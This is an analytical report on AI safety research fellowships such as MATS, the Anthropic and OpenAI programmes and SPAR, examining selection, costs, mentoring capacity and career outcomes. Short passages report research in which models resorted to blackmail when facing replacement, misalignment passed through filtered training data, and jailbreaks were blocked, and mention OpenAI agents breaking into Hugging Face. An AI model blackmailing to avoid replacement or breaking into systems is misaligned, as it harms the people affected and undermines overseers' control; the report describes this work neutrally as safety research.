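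For Summer 2026, MATS moved the early rounds of selection to a central review. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. In the track for experimental work, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Applicants may not use a language model to write their applications unless a particular test allows it. The numbers below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis apparently prepared for MATS from its own records.

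| Stage, Summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The other 63 people on the ranked lists went on a waiting list. Of the 108 people who had accepted an offer, 37% got their first-choice stream, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

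All this testing predicts performance only modestly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that application data account for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows in three successive cohorts. Scores on the standard coding test helped to predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings (MATS, 2026). This may be partly because most people who got in had scored well, which left little variation in their scores. Still, rising coding scores are weak evidence against the critic's view that MATS fellows were getting worse. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, so they don't settle the question either.

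### Ten or twelve weeks of research

Suppose Ines gets in. MATS has made its stipend and computing budget more generous over the past year:

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $12,500 | about $20,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $24,000 |

The autumn totals are ten times the weekly rates on MATS's home page.

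How Ines gets a project depends on her stream. In the "megastream", a coalition of mentors who share one application, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in the first week. Fellows have about a week to try some before they state their preferences. From week two, the person who pitched Ines's project is her primary mentor and makes the main decisions about it with her. Other researchers may join as co-mentors. Some attend only when the project needs them, while others are as involved as the primary mentor.

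MATS told its Summer 2026 fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours is not unusual. One mentor in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how ideal agents reason, offers an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting. In Winter 2023–24, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. Over ten weeks, that is 20 to 30 hours per fellow, in addition to any time the mentor spent on selection.

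Halfway through, fellows write a research plan. Ines would name a way AI could cause serious harm, explain how her project might help to prevent it, and set out what she planned to do and produce. In Winter 2023–24, ten former fellows marked the plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. The marks seem to be a poor measure of research ability, because they correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings, and the correlation has weakened over time. Writing the plan is also practice for applying for grants. Of the 42 fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, 30 succeeded.

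The programme ends with a symposium where fellows present their work. In Winter 2023–24, each fellow had ten minutes. Fellows often do not have a finished paper by the symposium, and MATS expects them to write up their results during the extension.

Most of the funding comes during the extension. For the Autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offers $7,680 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, for six to twelve months. Mentors stay involved but meet their fellows less often. Extensions were harder to get for the Winter 2023–24 cohort, because MATS also considered whether fellows had found outside funding. Of that cohort's 63 fellows, 50 applied and MATS accepted 36.

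### What research managers add

MATS used to offer fellows optional sessions, called Scholar Support, on planning, productivity and careers. The staff who ran them usually did not meet the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor might see different staff members, so staff could easily miss a problem the fellows shared.

In autumn 2023 MATS tried another arrangement with the fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. One staff member met each fellow every week to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute they needed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez, who received the answers in a weekly report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS made research management its main form of support starting with the next cohort.

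Research managers are valuable partly because they hear things mentors do not. Mentors help decide who gets an extension, so a fellow who is stuck has a reason to hide it from them. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on what the fellows thought. Another said that he or she heard about small problems in time for the next meeting, instead of much later or not at all.

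Fellows rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9 out of 10, and mentors rated theirs at 7.7. The median fellow would have wanted a $1,000 grant to give it up, and the median mentor $3,000. Both groups thought it had helped them get about 10% more done.

It is less clear whether research managers allow a mentor to take more fellows. The median mentor gained four productive hours over the ten weeks, and the average was 8.9. If a fellow takes 20 to 30 hours, making room for one more would require the savings of three to five mentors. These are rough guesses by busy people, and MATS expected the benefit to grow once more of its mentors had as many fellows as they wanted. But on this evidence, research managers do more to improve supervision than to let mentors supervise more fellows. Hiring them may also mean competing for scarce people with research experience. Two fifths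 of the mentors who had a research manager thought that person could use more research experience, and MATS decided to look for it when hiring.

### Growth by adding mentors

MATS says it began in late 2021. Its first five programmes trained 213 people under 47 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki. This encyclopaedia is machine-written, so its figures, including those for Summer 2025 below, need some caution. The fifth programme was Winter 2023–24, so the first four would have averaged fewer than 40 fellows each.

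| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The retrospective on Winter 2023–24 gives 20 mentors in its summary but lists 23 names. The list counts members of a New York University group individually, although they mentored as a team. The Summer 2026 total also appears to count individuals. Because that programme has many co-mentors, the ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor understates a mentor's average load, which is 1.2 multiplied by the average number of mentors per fellow. If every fellow had two mentors, each mentor would have an average of 2.4 fellows.

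In its statistics for Winter 2024–25, MATS counts researchers who mentor together as one mentor. By this count, the median fellow had a mentor with three fellows, up from two the previous summer. The load per team therefore rose for a while, although the overall trend in the table was downward.

MATS grew by finding new mentors and did not, on average, ask more of each one. It roughly doubled its number of fellows while enlisting four or five times as many mentors. For the average mentor's load in Summer 2026 to match the Winter 2023–24 figure, each fellow would need more than two mentors, and several streams, including Nanda's, have only one.

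Some MATS mentors are former fellows. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored at MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London safety organisation Apollo Research, has also been both a fellow and a mentor. A fellowship can therefore increase the supply of mentors, but this takes some years.

Funding seems to limit MATS less than it did. In Winter 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford all the fellows its mentors wanted. After former fellows said they would have come for less, it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 more places. The Winter 2027 stipend is back at the equivalent of $40 an hour. Kidd described MATS as well funded when he set out its plans for 2026, which were to expand the summer and winter programmes from 100 fellows each to 120 and to add an autumn programme. The first autumn cohort began on 28 September 2026,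 and MATS now intends to run three programmes a year. If all three had 120 places, it would train 360 people a year instead of 200.

### What fellows and mentors thought of it

Fellows rate MATS highly. In Winter 2023–24 they put their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of 10 on average and rated their mentors 8.1. Mentoring was the most valuable part for 38% of them, and half of the others chose their peers. A later cohort rated the programme 9.4. In MATS's 2024 survey of former fellows, 82% said their peers had been at least a significant part of the value, and 72% said the same of mentoring. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train more people with the same mentors, because a larger cohort has more peers in it. But it doesn't follow that peers could replace mentors, since the mentors picked the peers and gave them something to work on.

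Some fellows had poor experiences that the averages don't show. One fellow with a remote mentor had just one 20- to 30-minute meeting a week towards the end and did most of the project alone.

Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.2. Of the 56 fellows they assessed, they thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a research organisation. The mentors had chosen these fellows themselves, so their forecasts are probably somewhat optimistic.

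The benefits mentors reported most often were the satisfaction of helping new researchers, mentoring experience, and progress for AI safety or their own projects. Far fewer than expected said the programme had advanced their own agenda. Rocket and colleagues think first-time mentors hoped for more than is possible in ten weeks. Mentors estimated that they had become 18% better at mentoring. One said the programme had enabled them to supervise a given number of people three to six months sooner, and planned to take two or three interns that summer instead of one or two. For 74% of mentors, mentoring took time from projects they would otherwise have pursued. In the short run, mentoring at MATS therefore tends to reduce the work researchers do on their own projects, and the benefit to them is largely the ability to mentor more people later.

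### Where former fellows go

When MATS advertised its Summer 2026 programme, it reported 446 fellows over four years. About 80% of former fellows worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups.

Both percentages are easy to misread. Kidd says that 80% of fellows from before 2025 work on AI safety, so the figure does not cover all 446 fellows. For the Winter 2027 round, MATS gives a figure of 75% for fellows from before 2026. This may be lower only because recent fellows have had less time to find a job. Kidd's 10% includes people who founded teams as well as those who founded organisations, and several founders may share one organisation, so 10% of 446 does not mean 45 new organisations.

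A bigger difficulty is knowing what the fellows would have done without the programme. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows later work in AI safety. MATS would report 80% whether the programme added 50 people to the field, because 30 of them were going to enter it anyway, or only five, because 75 were.

MATS selects strictly for research ability and a strong wish to work on AI safety, and people with both are the most likely to succeed without the programme. This makes it more plausible that fellows' later success owes less to MATS than it appears. At the start of the Winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of fellows said they would otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and 13% with a mentor. Only 21% expected that they would have been at a technology company outside alignment. In the 2024 survey, 30% of former fellows said they would have taken part without a stipend.

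Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that hiring a fellow adds to the field only if nobody equally good would have taken the job. If Ines gets a post at AISI and the runner-up was just as able, the fellowship has changed little except who works there, unless the runner-up then leaves the field.

In MATS's 2024 survey of former fellows, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and about a quarter said that MATS had sped it up by at least a month. Fewer than half of those contacted replied, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A 2025 survey had 123 volunteer respondents, and MATS warns that successful fellows were more likely to answer. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 their mentor's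 reference. If much of the benefit is a better CV or a reference, MATS may partly be helping fellows get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

The best evidence that MATS has an effect comes from particular cases. Hobbhahn says Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust one another, and several of Apollo's had met and watched each other work in the programme. Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. He thinks Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

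### The comparison with narrowly rejected applicants

A better test would compare fellows with people who almost became fellows. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety, proposes a regression discontinuity design. Every applicant has a score, and those above a cut-off get a place. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly the same in ability and motivation, so a jump in later outcomes at that point is a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect. She suggests checking which applicants work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which an analyst can mostly find out from public profiles.

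MATS looks well suited to a comparison between fellows and waitlisted applicants. A fair comparison needs applicants who are hard to tell apart, and the unsigned analysis concludes that ranking those within the top fifth on their application data is "largely guesswork". The 63 people on the Summer 2026 waiting list could serve as the comparison group. Each stream has its own ranked list, so the analyst would have to compare people within streams. Mentors also learn things from interviews that the scores don't record, and some of the difference between the groups would reflect that knowledge.

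If 75% of the 126 people with offers later worked in the field, a simple comparison with the 63 on the waiting list would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, because the groups are small. Pooling four such cohorts would lower that threshold to about ten points. A comparison limited to people closest to the admission cutoff would need more cohorts to detect the same difference.

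Many rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports 569 returning applicants for Summer 2026, about a quarter of the total. Others go to a different fellowship. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would then measure the value of MATS over the next-best option, which is useful for deciding whether to fund MATS but is little help in judging the value of fellowships in general.

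Nobody has published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, and none had released any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of MATS, had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but never published the investigations, and that MATS was working on a new impact analysis.

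Kidd's main defence is that MATS exists to get strong people into the field sooner, and that it would make no sense to turn them away because they might have managed alone. If advanced AI is only a few years off, gaining a year matters a good deal. But an analyst could also measure the time gained by comparing how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection take to reach their first safety job.

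He also resisted another commenter's suggestion that MATS admit some applicants at random, because a lottery might waste the time of its best mentors, who volunteer and insist on choosing their own fellows. That worry is reasonable, but it does not apply to a study of past applicants, which would not change how fellows are selected.

Other critics doubted that the design would look at the right people. One MATS staff member found it plausible that between one and five fellows account for most of a cohort's impact, and such people are rarely borderline applicants. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right about getting jobs, but Hobbhahn's account suggests she is less right about founding organisations, where even a very able person needs to meet the right partners. A funder would learn from a study of near-misses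 whether to pay for the last 20 places in a cohort, but the study could easily miss the effect of the fellowship on someone who goes on to start an organisation like Apollo.

### What a fellow costs

Kidd gave the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 as $40,800, which excludes most of what MATS would spend anyway on its offices and permanent staff. On the Summer 2026 terms, the stipend and computing budget come to $27,000, which leaves $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and extra support. If those costs are the same in Winter 2027, the more generous terms raise the total to $57,000 ($19,200 + $24,000 + $13,800).

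The extension costs more than the programme. At $15,680 a month ($7,680 + $8,000), six months cost about $94,000 and twelve months about $188,000. If three quarters of fellows continue, the extension adds an average of $71,000 to $141,000 for each person who starts, bringing the total to roughly $130,000 to $200,000. The total would be lower if fellows left some of their computing budget unspent, and higher if it included a share of the fixed costs and the mentors' unpaid hours.

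Much of this money pays for research that may be worth funding in its own right, so it isn't purely a training cost. For a funder who cares only about adding people to the field, the cost per additional researcher depends on how much MATS raises a fellow's chance of working in AI safety, and nobody has published that number. At the lower figure of $130,000 per fellow, each additional researcher costs about $260,000 if MATS raises that chance by 50 percentage points, and $1.3 million if it raises it by ten.

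## Company fellowships and large remote programmes

MATS relies on volunteer mentors, few of whom can take another fellow without slowing their own work. An AI company can instead let its staff mentor during working hours, on questions it wants answered anyway. A part-time remote programme can accept less senior mentors and ask each for a few hours a week.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic took its first fellows in early 2025. In the year before it announced the programme, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. It wanted to reach more engineers and scientists who were unsure how to enter the field. Anthropic originally offered fellows, who were not its employees, six months of full-time collaboration, $2,100 a week, and about $10,000 a month each for computing and other research costs.

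The programme is now shorter, at four months, but Anthropic still provides about $60,000 per fellow for computing, or about $15,000 a month. Per week, this is about 70% more than MATS offers in its Winter 2027 round.

Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor, much as in the MATS megastream. Fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers listing, lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and the Anthropic Institute, which covers economics and policy. Applicants need strong Python but no doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning, so Ines could apply.

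An applicant to Anthropic's fellowship would probably not get in. The figure people often quote, 32 fellows from over 2,000 applicants, gives an acceptance rate of at most 1.6%. They often call this "under 1.3%", but that would require more than about 2,460 applicants. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) also lists a rate near 1.6%, taken from a May 2026 LessWrong guide. Anthropic gives no acceptance rate in its call for the next cohorts. If 1.6% is right, the offer rate at MATS for Summer 2026, which was 6%, was between three and four times as high.

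Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows so far, over 65% of whom have published work from the fellowship. That share may rise, because the latest fellows have had little time to finish their work. Several fellows can share a paper, so the 130 or more who have published don't necessarily represent 130 separate papers.

Some of the papers are substantial. In one, on "subliminal learning", fellows took a "teacher" model with a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, though the data never mentioned owls. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when the two shared a base model. This is a practical problem for developers, who often train one model on the output of another.

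Another fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic made this method a key part of its "ASL3" safeguards, which it requires when it releases models above a certain level of risk. A newcomer at a university could have written the same paper, but would have found it much harder to get a company to use the method.

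The company can also offer fellows jobs, and over 35% of those from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. If those cohorts include nearly all of the 200 fellows, that is about 70 people, which is a lot for a company where Glass.ai found 119 safety staff in early 2026. Anthropic can judge these candidates on four months of work, and the 35% is good evidence that the fellowship helps it recruit. As with MATS's figures, it is weaker evidence that the programme adds people to the field.

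It is also unclear how many mentors the programme adds. Anthropic's researchers already mentor at MATS, and mentoring company fellows leaves them less time for MATS fellows. Mentor capacity grows only if Anthropic persuades staff who would not have mentored elsewhere to do so, or lets its researchers mentor in time they would have spent on other work. A company can do this more easily than an outside programme can, because it sets its researchers' priorities.

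### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's fellows work at a greater distance from the company. OpenAI (2026) describes its Safety Fellowship as a pilot for external researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a centre that houses safety researchers. They get an OpenAI mentor, a monthly stipend and support with computing, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

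OpenAI's announcement did not include the stipend or the number of places. For comparison, Constellation's five-month Astra fellowship pays $8,400 a month, according to cleverhack.

The main restriction is that fellows get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The API lets them send prompts to a model and receive its answers, so they can test how it behaves, but they cannot examine its internal computations or see what OpenAI trained it on. A fellow who wanted to do interpretability would need a model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. OpenAI's priorities suit these limits, since they include safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, all of which an outsider can study to some extent.

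OpenAI announced the fellowship on 6 April 2026, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) adds that OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when that article appeared.

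The timing by itself proves little. OpenAI must have started arranging mentors, a host and an application process before the investigation was published, although a company usually knows that a long investigation is coming. The Next Web also made a better criticism, that OpenAI was sending outsiders to work on safety at arm's length instead of rebuilding its internal teams. An outsider with API credits can't inspect a model before its release or argue against a decision about its training, so the fellowship is no substitute for an internal team. OpenAI did not present it as one. The fellowship's stated aims were to support independent research and develop new talent, and it could do both even if everything in *The New Yorker* was true.

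### Whose questions, and whose careers

A company that provides the mentor, the computing budget, the research question and perhaps the first job has a lot of influence over a newcomer. Anthropic is open about part of this and says that fellows work on questions aligned with its own research priorities. These are fairly broad and include overseeing models more capable than their overseers, controlling untrustworthy models, interpretability, security, and model welfare. But someone who wants to study how strictly the law should treat AI companies would have reason to look for a mentor elsewhere, even with the Anthropic Institute's policy track. Two of the five tracks, "systems and performance" and "reinforcement learning", are also named after skills that companies use to build more capable models, which won't reassure people who already think that growth in the field helps the companies.

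Anthropic's record eases some of this worry. Fellows have publicly released their tools, including one that partly traces the steps a model takes to reach an answer, so researchers elsewhere can use it on the models it supports. They have also studied subjects that are awkward for the industry. In one project, they placed 16 leading models from several companies in simulated workplaces where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Anthropic publicises this project, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted only flattering research. Still, outsiders can't tell from the published projects which questions mentors never proposed.

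Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organisations, but does not give a number. It should be possible to check this independently. *Where do AI safety fellows go* presents a dataset of more than 600 former fellows and suggests using it to work out which fellowships lead to which companies, and how many people are still in the field one, two or three years later. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether company fellows are more likely than MATS fellows with similar skills to end up at a company.

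Anthropic keeps its fellows close to its own research and hires many of them, while OpenAI gives its fellows more independence but fewer resources. Jan Leike, who has worked at both companies, helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team until May 2024, when he left saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His recommendation now appears at the top of Anthropic's call for fellows.

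### SPAR

Ines could join SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, without leaving her job. SPAR is remote and unpaid, lasts three months, and typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week. It is open to undergraduates, graduate students and professionals. Many of its participants, called mentees, have never done research.

SPAR advertised more than 130 projects for its round from 16 February to 16 May 2026, and described the round as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship. Kidd says MATS is the largest such programme. Both claims can be right, since SPAR has more participants and MATS is full-time.

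Mentors apply first, each with a project. Applicants then choose projects, and mentors review applications as they arrive. SPAR listed 137 projects for that spring. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to find patterns inside a model that accompany deception or power-seeking, and to use them to stop the model before it acts. In another, Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio planned to draw lessons from other kinds of regulation for screening orders for synthetic DNA. The round ends with a Demo Day, where mentees present their work to safety organisations that might hire them.

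SPAR finds so many mentors partly because it requires less time and experience than the full-time programmes. Mentors can commit anything from two to ten hours a week, and SPAR typically looks for the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Some mentors come from Google DeepMind, AISI, RAND and well-known universities, but someone who finished MATS last month, and might wait years to mentor there, could also lead a project. SPAR can therefore use mentor capacity that the full-time programmes don't, and its mentors get practice in managing research before they have to do it full-time.

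Each mentee receives less in a large remote programme. A mentor two years into research has less research taste to pass on than one with ten years' experience, and employers are less likely to recognise their name on a reference. A mentor who gives two hours a week to a team of four has half an hour for each person. A mentee who works five hours a week for thirteen weeks does 65 hours, which is less than two weeks of full-time work. At 20 hours a week, the total is 260 hours, a little over half of the 480 that a MATS fellow would work in twelve 40-hour weeks.

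According to Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs SPAR, the programme has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, and it expected to accept well over 500 mentees in its latest round. If they all work between 5 and 20 hours a week, they put in about as many hours as 60 to 250 full-time fellows. The summer MATS cohort of 120 falls within that range, so SPAR may not produce more research than MATS, even though it has more participants.

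Applications have grown faster than places. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It has 500 places, so about 8% of applicants get in. According to the LessWrong guide from May, the rate at part-time remote programmes was closer to 20%, so even this easier route is becoming selective. Many applicants said recent events had drawn them to the subject, such as the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has risen too.

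Good evidence on what happens to mentees afterwards is scarce. In what it calls a shallow retrospective, Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants' current jobs, and staff then checked each case by hand. Kairos considers the count conservative and believes its programmes deserve most of the credit for a large fraction of these jobs, partly because many of the people hadn't dealt with any other AI safety programme. That argument is reasonable, but some of them might have found another way into the field without Kairos. The 80 also include people from its university groups, and Kairos doesn't say how many participants it has had in total, so there is no placement rate for SPAR.

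AI Safety Camp is another part-time remote programme built around teams. According to cleverhack, the camp's latest applications for team places open on 13 November 2026 and close on 29 November.

### What Kairos plans to do with $50 million

Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS, to cover two years. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the time of the announcement, and it wanted 18 by the end of the year.

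For most of its history, Kairos kept the cost of each additional participant low. It now intends to spend more on SPAR's computing and staff, and to hire research managers for newer and less experienced mentors. At MATS, research managers improved supervision more than they increased the number of fellows a mentor could take. They might increase capacity more at SPAR, where a manager's help could allow first-time mentors to run projects they would not otherwise have attempted, but nobody has tested this yet.

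Much of Kairos's plan covers work other than research fellowships. Kairos will expand its support for university groups, where its Pathfinder programme has already grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and run more short in-person workshops of about 30 people. It is also building Talent Commons, a database where programmes can share information about consenting participants, so that employers can find people a fellowship has already assessed. It plans to open an incubator for new projects and organisations in early 2027. Kairos has not published how it will divide the money, so the amount for SPAR is unknown.

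Kairos takes this broad approach because it no longer thinks researchers are the scarcest people in the field. After speaking to about 30 senior leaders over six months, Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that the field lacks generalists, meaning people who run programmes, manage teams and found organisations, much like those MATS calls Amplifiers. They reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract five or fewer. They also thought additional researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially those outside the top tenth. The two organisations were launching a residency for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in the conclusion, but Kairos also runs SPAR and had at least as much reason to say the field needs more researchers.

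Kairos also now estimates that its best participants will take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from one to three years. Late recruits would be worth much more under short timelines if they could all move this quickly, but for SPAR the estimate covers roughly the most promising tenth of participants. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to start sooner. It is hard to know how many others could or should do the same.

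One reader of Kairos's announcement warned against growing too fast, and worried that Kairos was taking on too many projects and that their success would be hard to judge. Another asked how Kairos would stop its participants from helping AI companies move faster. The organiser of a university group replied that Kairos selects for people who care about the risks and also supports policy work. The questioner was not satisfied, and wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs in which they think they are making things worse. The announcement does not include such a programme.

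### How many places there are, and in what

The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 comes from the same April article, in which Kairos and Constellation counted over 20 research fellowships. They did not show how they reached the total, and a large figure supported their argument that research places far outnumber places for generalists, of which they counted about 300.

A rough check suggests the estimate is about right. SPAR's latest round has over 500 places. If its spring round had 400, and MATS takes 300 fellows a year and Anthropic 100, these three programmes account for about 1,300. The other 17 or so would then need 40 to 70 fellows each, which is plausible.

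About two fifths of the fellows in this total would be SPAR mentees, some of whom work only five hours a week. The total also counts some people more than once, because the usual route goes from one programme to the next, and someone can take SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn. The number of newcomers who do several months of full-time research in a year is therefore well below 2,000, and may be closer to 1,000.

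The projects on offer also show what senior people want newcomers to work on. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg collected the projects and mentor streams published by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for research jobs in the field, regards each project as "more like a bet than a menu" because a mentor is committing time to a question. In Garg's view, the four lists together show which questions the field thinks are worth new researchers' time.

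SPAR's own figures for Spring 2026 give a picture of one large programme. SPAR counted its projects by area as follows:

| Area | Projects |
|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | about 58 |
| Policy and governance | about 45 |
| Security | about 21 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 |
| Biosecurity | 11 |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 |
| AI welfare | 6 |

The numbers add up to 166, so some of the 137 projects must fall under more than one heading. Mechanistic interpretability accounts for about 13% of projects, whereas interpretability of all kinds makes up 28% of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. About a third of the projects concern policy and governance, which those conferences rarely publish and AI companies have less reason to supervise. This suggests that SPAR does more than train additional people for work that companies and universities already do.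 The project counts are only a rough guide to how many people work in each area, because one project may take a single mentee and another six.

The table below compares the programmes, with MATS for reference. The outcomes can't be added together, because someone who goes from SPAR to MATS to Anthropic may count as a success for all three.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Mentors | Cohort size | Known outcomes |
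|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, full-time | $2,100 a week at first; current rate unknown | Anthropic staff | Unknown; over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published; over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount unknown | OpenAI staff | Unknown | None yet; first cohort ends February 2027 |
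| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Unpaid | Researchers from many organisations, 2–10 hours a week | Over 500 expected in the latest round | About 80 people in full-time safety jobs from all Kairos programmes; SPAR's share unknown |
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time, length unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time | $15,000 | Volunteers from companies, non-profits and government | 120 planned | 75% of fellows from before 2026 work in the field |

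## Why the shortage of senior mentors limits growth

Fellowships train far more people each year than the field seems to hire. One explanation MATS heard when it interviewed employers in late 2025 is that an organisation may have the money to hire juniors but nobody free to supervise them.

### What employers told MATS

John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, with guidance and editing from Kidd. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to pick the organisations, which included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Teichman mostly spoke to founders, hiring managers and people who lead teams or programmes. Fewer of the interviews were about governance, so the findings mainly describe technical work.

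Technical organisations said they were short of senior people who could supervise others well. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the supervision gets worse, though Teichman does not say how many. An organisation that hires quickly can overwhelm its senior staff.

Suppose an organisation has two senior researchers who can each supervise for four hours a week. If a novice needs four hours of supervision a week and an independent researcher needs one, the organisation can take on two novices or eight independent researchers. It will prefer the independent researchers even if they cost much more. Teichman found that employers in this position looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute straight away. Ines would have had about three months of supervised research by the end of a fellowship, so these employers would find it hard to accept her.

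Leaving the training of novices to others makes sense for each employer but is bad for the field, because most independent researchers were once novices whom somebody had to train. An employer who trains a novice may also lose the new researcher to another employer, which is a further reason not to do the training.

The shortage of supervision also helps explain why the interviewees trusted references more than credentials. A bad hire costs a salary and uses up supervision time that could have gone to someone better. An employer can't tell from a published paper how often the first author got stuck and needed help, but someone who worked with her can. The interviewees suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which could test four or five times as many candidates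 as a normal fellowship but would produce less research. Such trials would help employers find people who already need little supervision, but would do less for people who still need training.

MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and Teichman doesn't say how many interviewees made each point. MATS also has a stake in some of the conclusions, such as that fellowships are an important route to hiring, and it asks for donations at the end of the report. The finding about supervision is less convenient for MATS because it implies that many fellows will be hard to place.

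Other evidence for the shortage is weaker than it looks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but its author acknowledges relying heavily on MATS and Kidd, so it is not independent evidence. She adds that research by BlueDot supports the same conclusion. The apparent change since 2024 is also hard to interpret. Supervision may have come up more often in 2025 partly because Teichman spoke to more people who hire, whereas yams and colleagues also interviewed social scientists and strategists.

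### How fast mentors can multiply

A simple model shows what would have to be true for the field to train its own way out of the shortage. Let *S* be the number of mentors. Each takes *k* fellows a year, a share *q* of fellows become mentors *L* years later, and a share *a* of mentors leave each year. If the number of mentors grows by the same factor *g* every year, there were S/g^L of them *L* years ago. They trained kS/g^L fellows, of whom qkS/g^L are now ready to mentor. Adding the current mentors who stay gives next year's total, gS. Dividing everything by *S* gives:

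g = (1 − a) + qk/g^L

Suppose each mentor takes three fellows a year, 5% of fellows become mentors after three years, and 5% of mentors leave each year. If there are 100 mentors now, there were about 81 three years ago. They trained about 244 fellows, of whom 12 now become mentors. Five mentors leave, so the total rises to 107.

| Change to the starting values | Yearly growth in mentors | Time to double |
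|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10 years |
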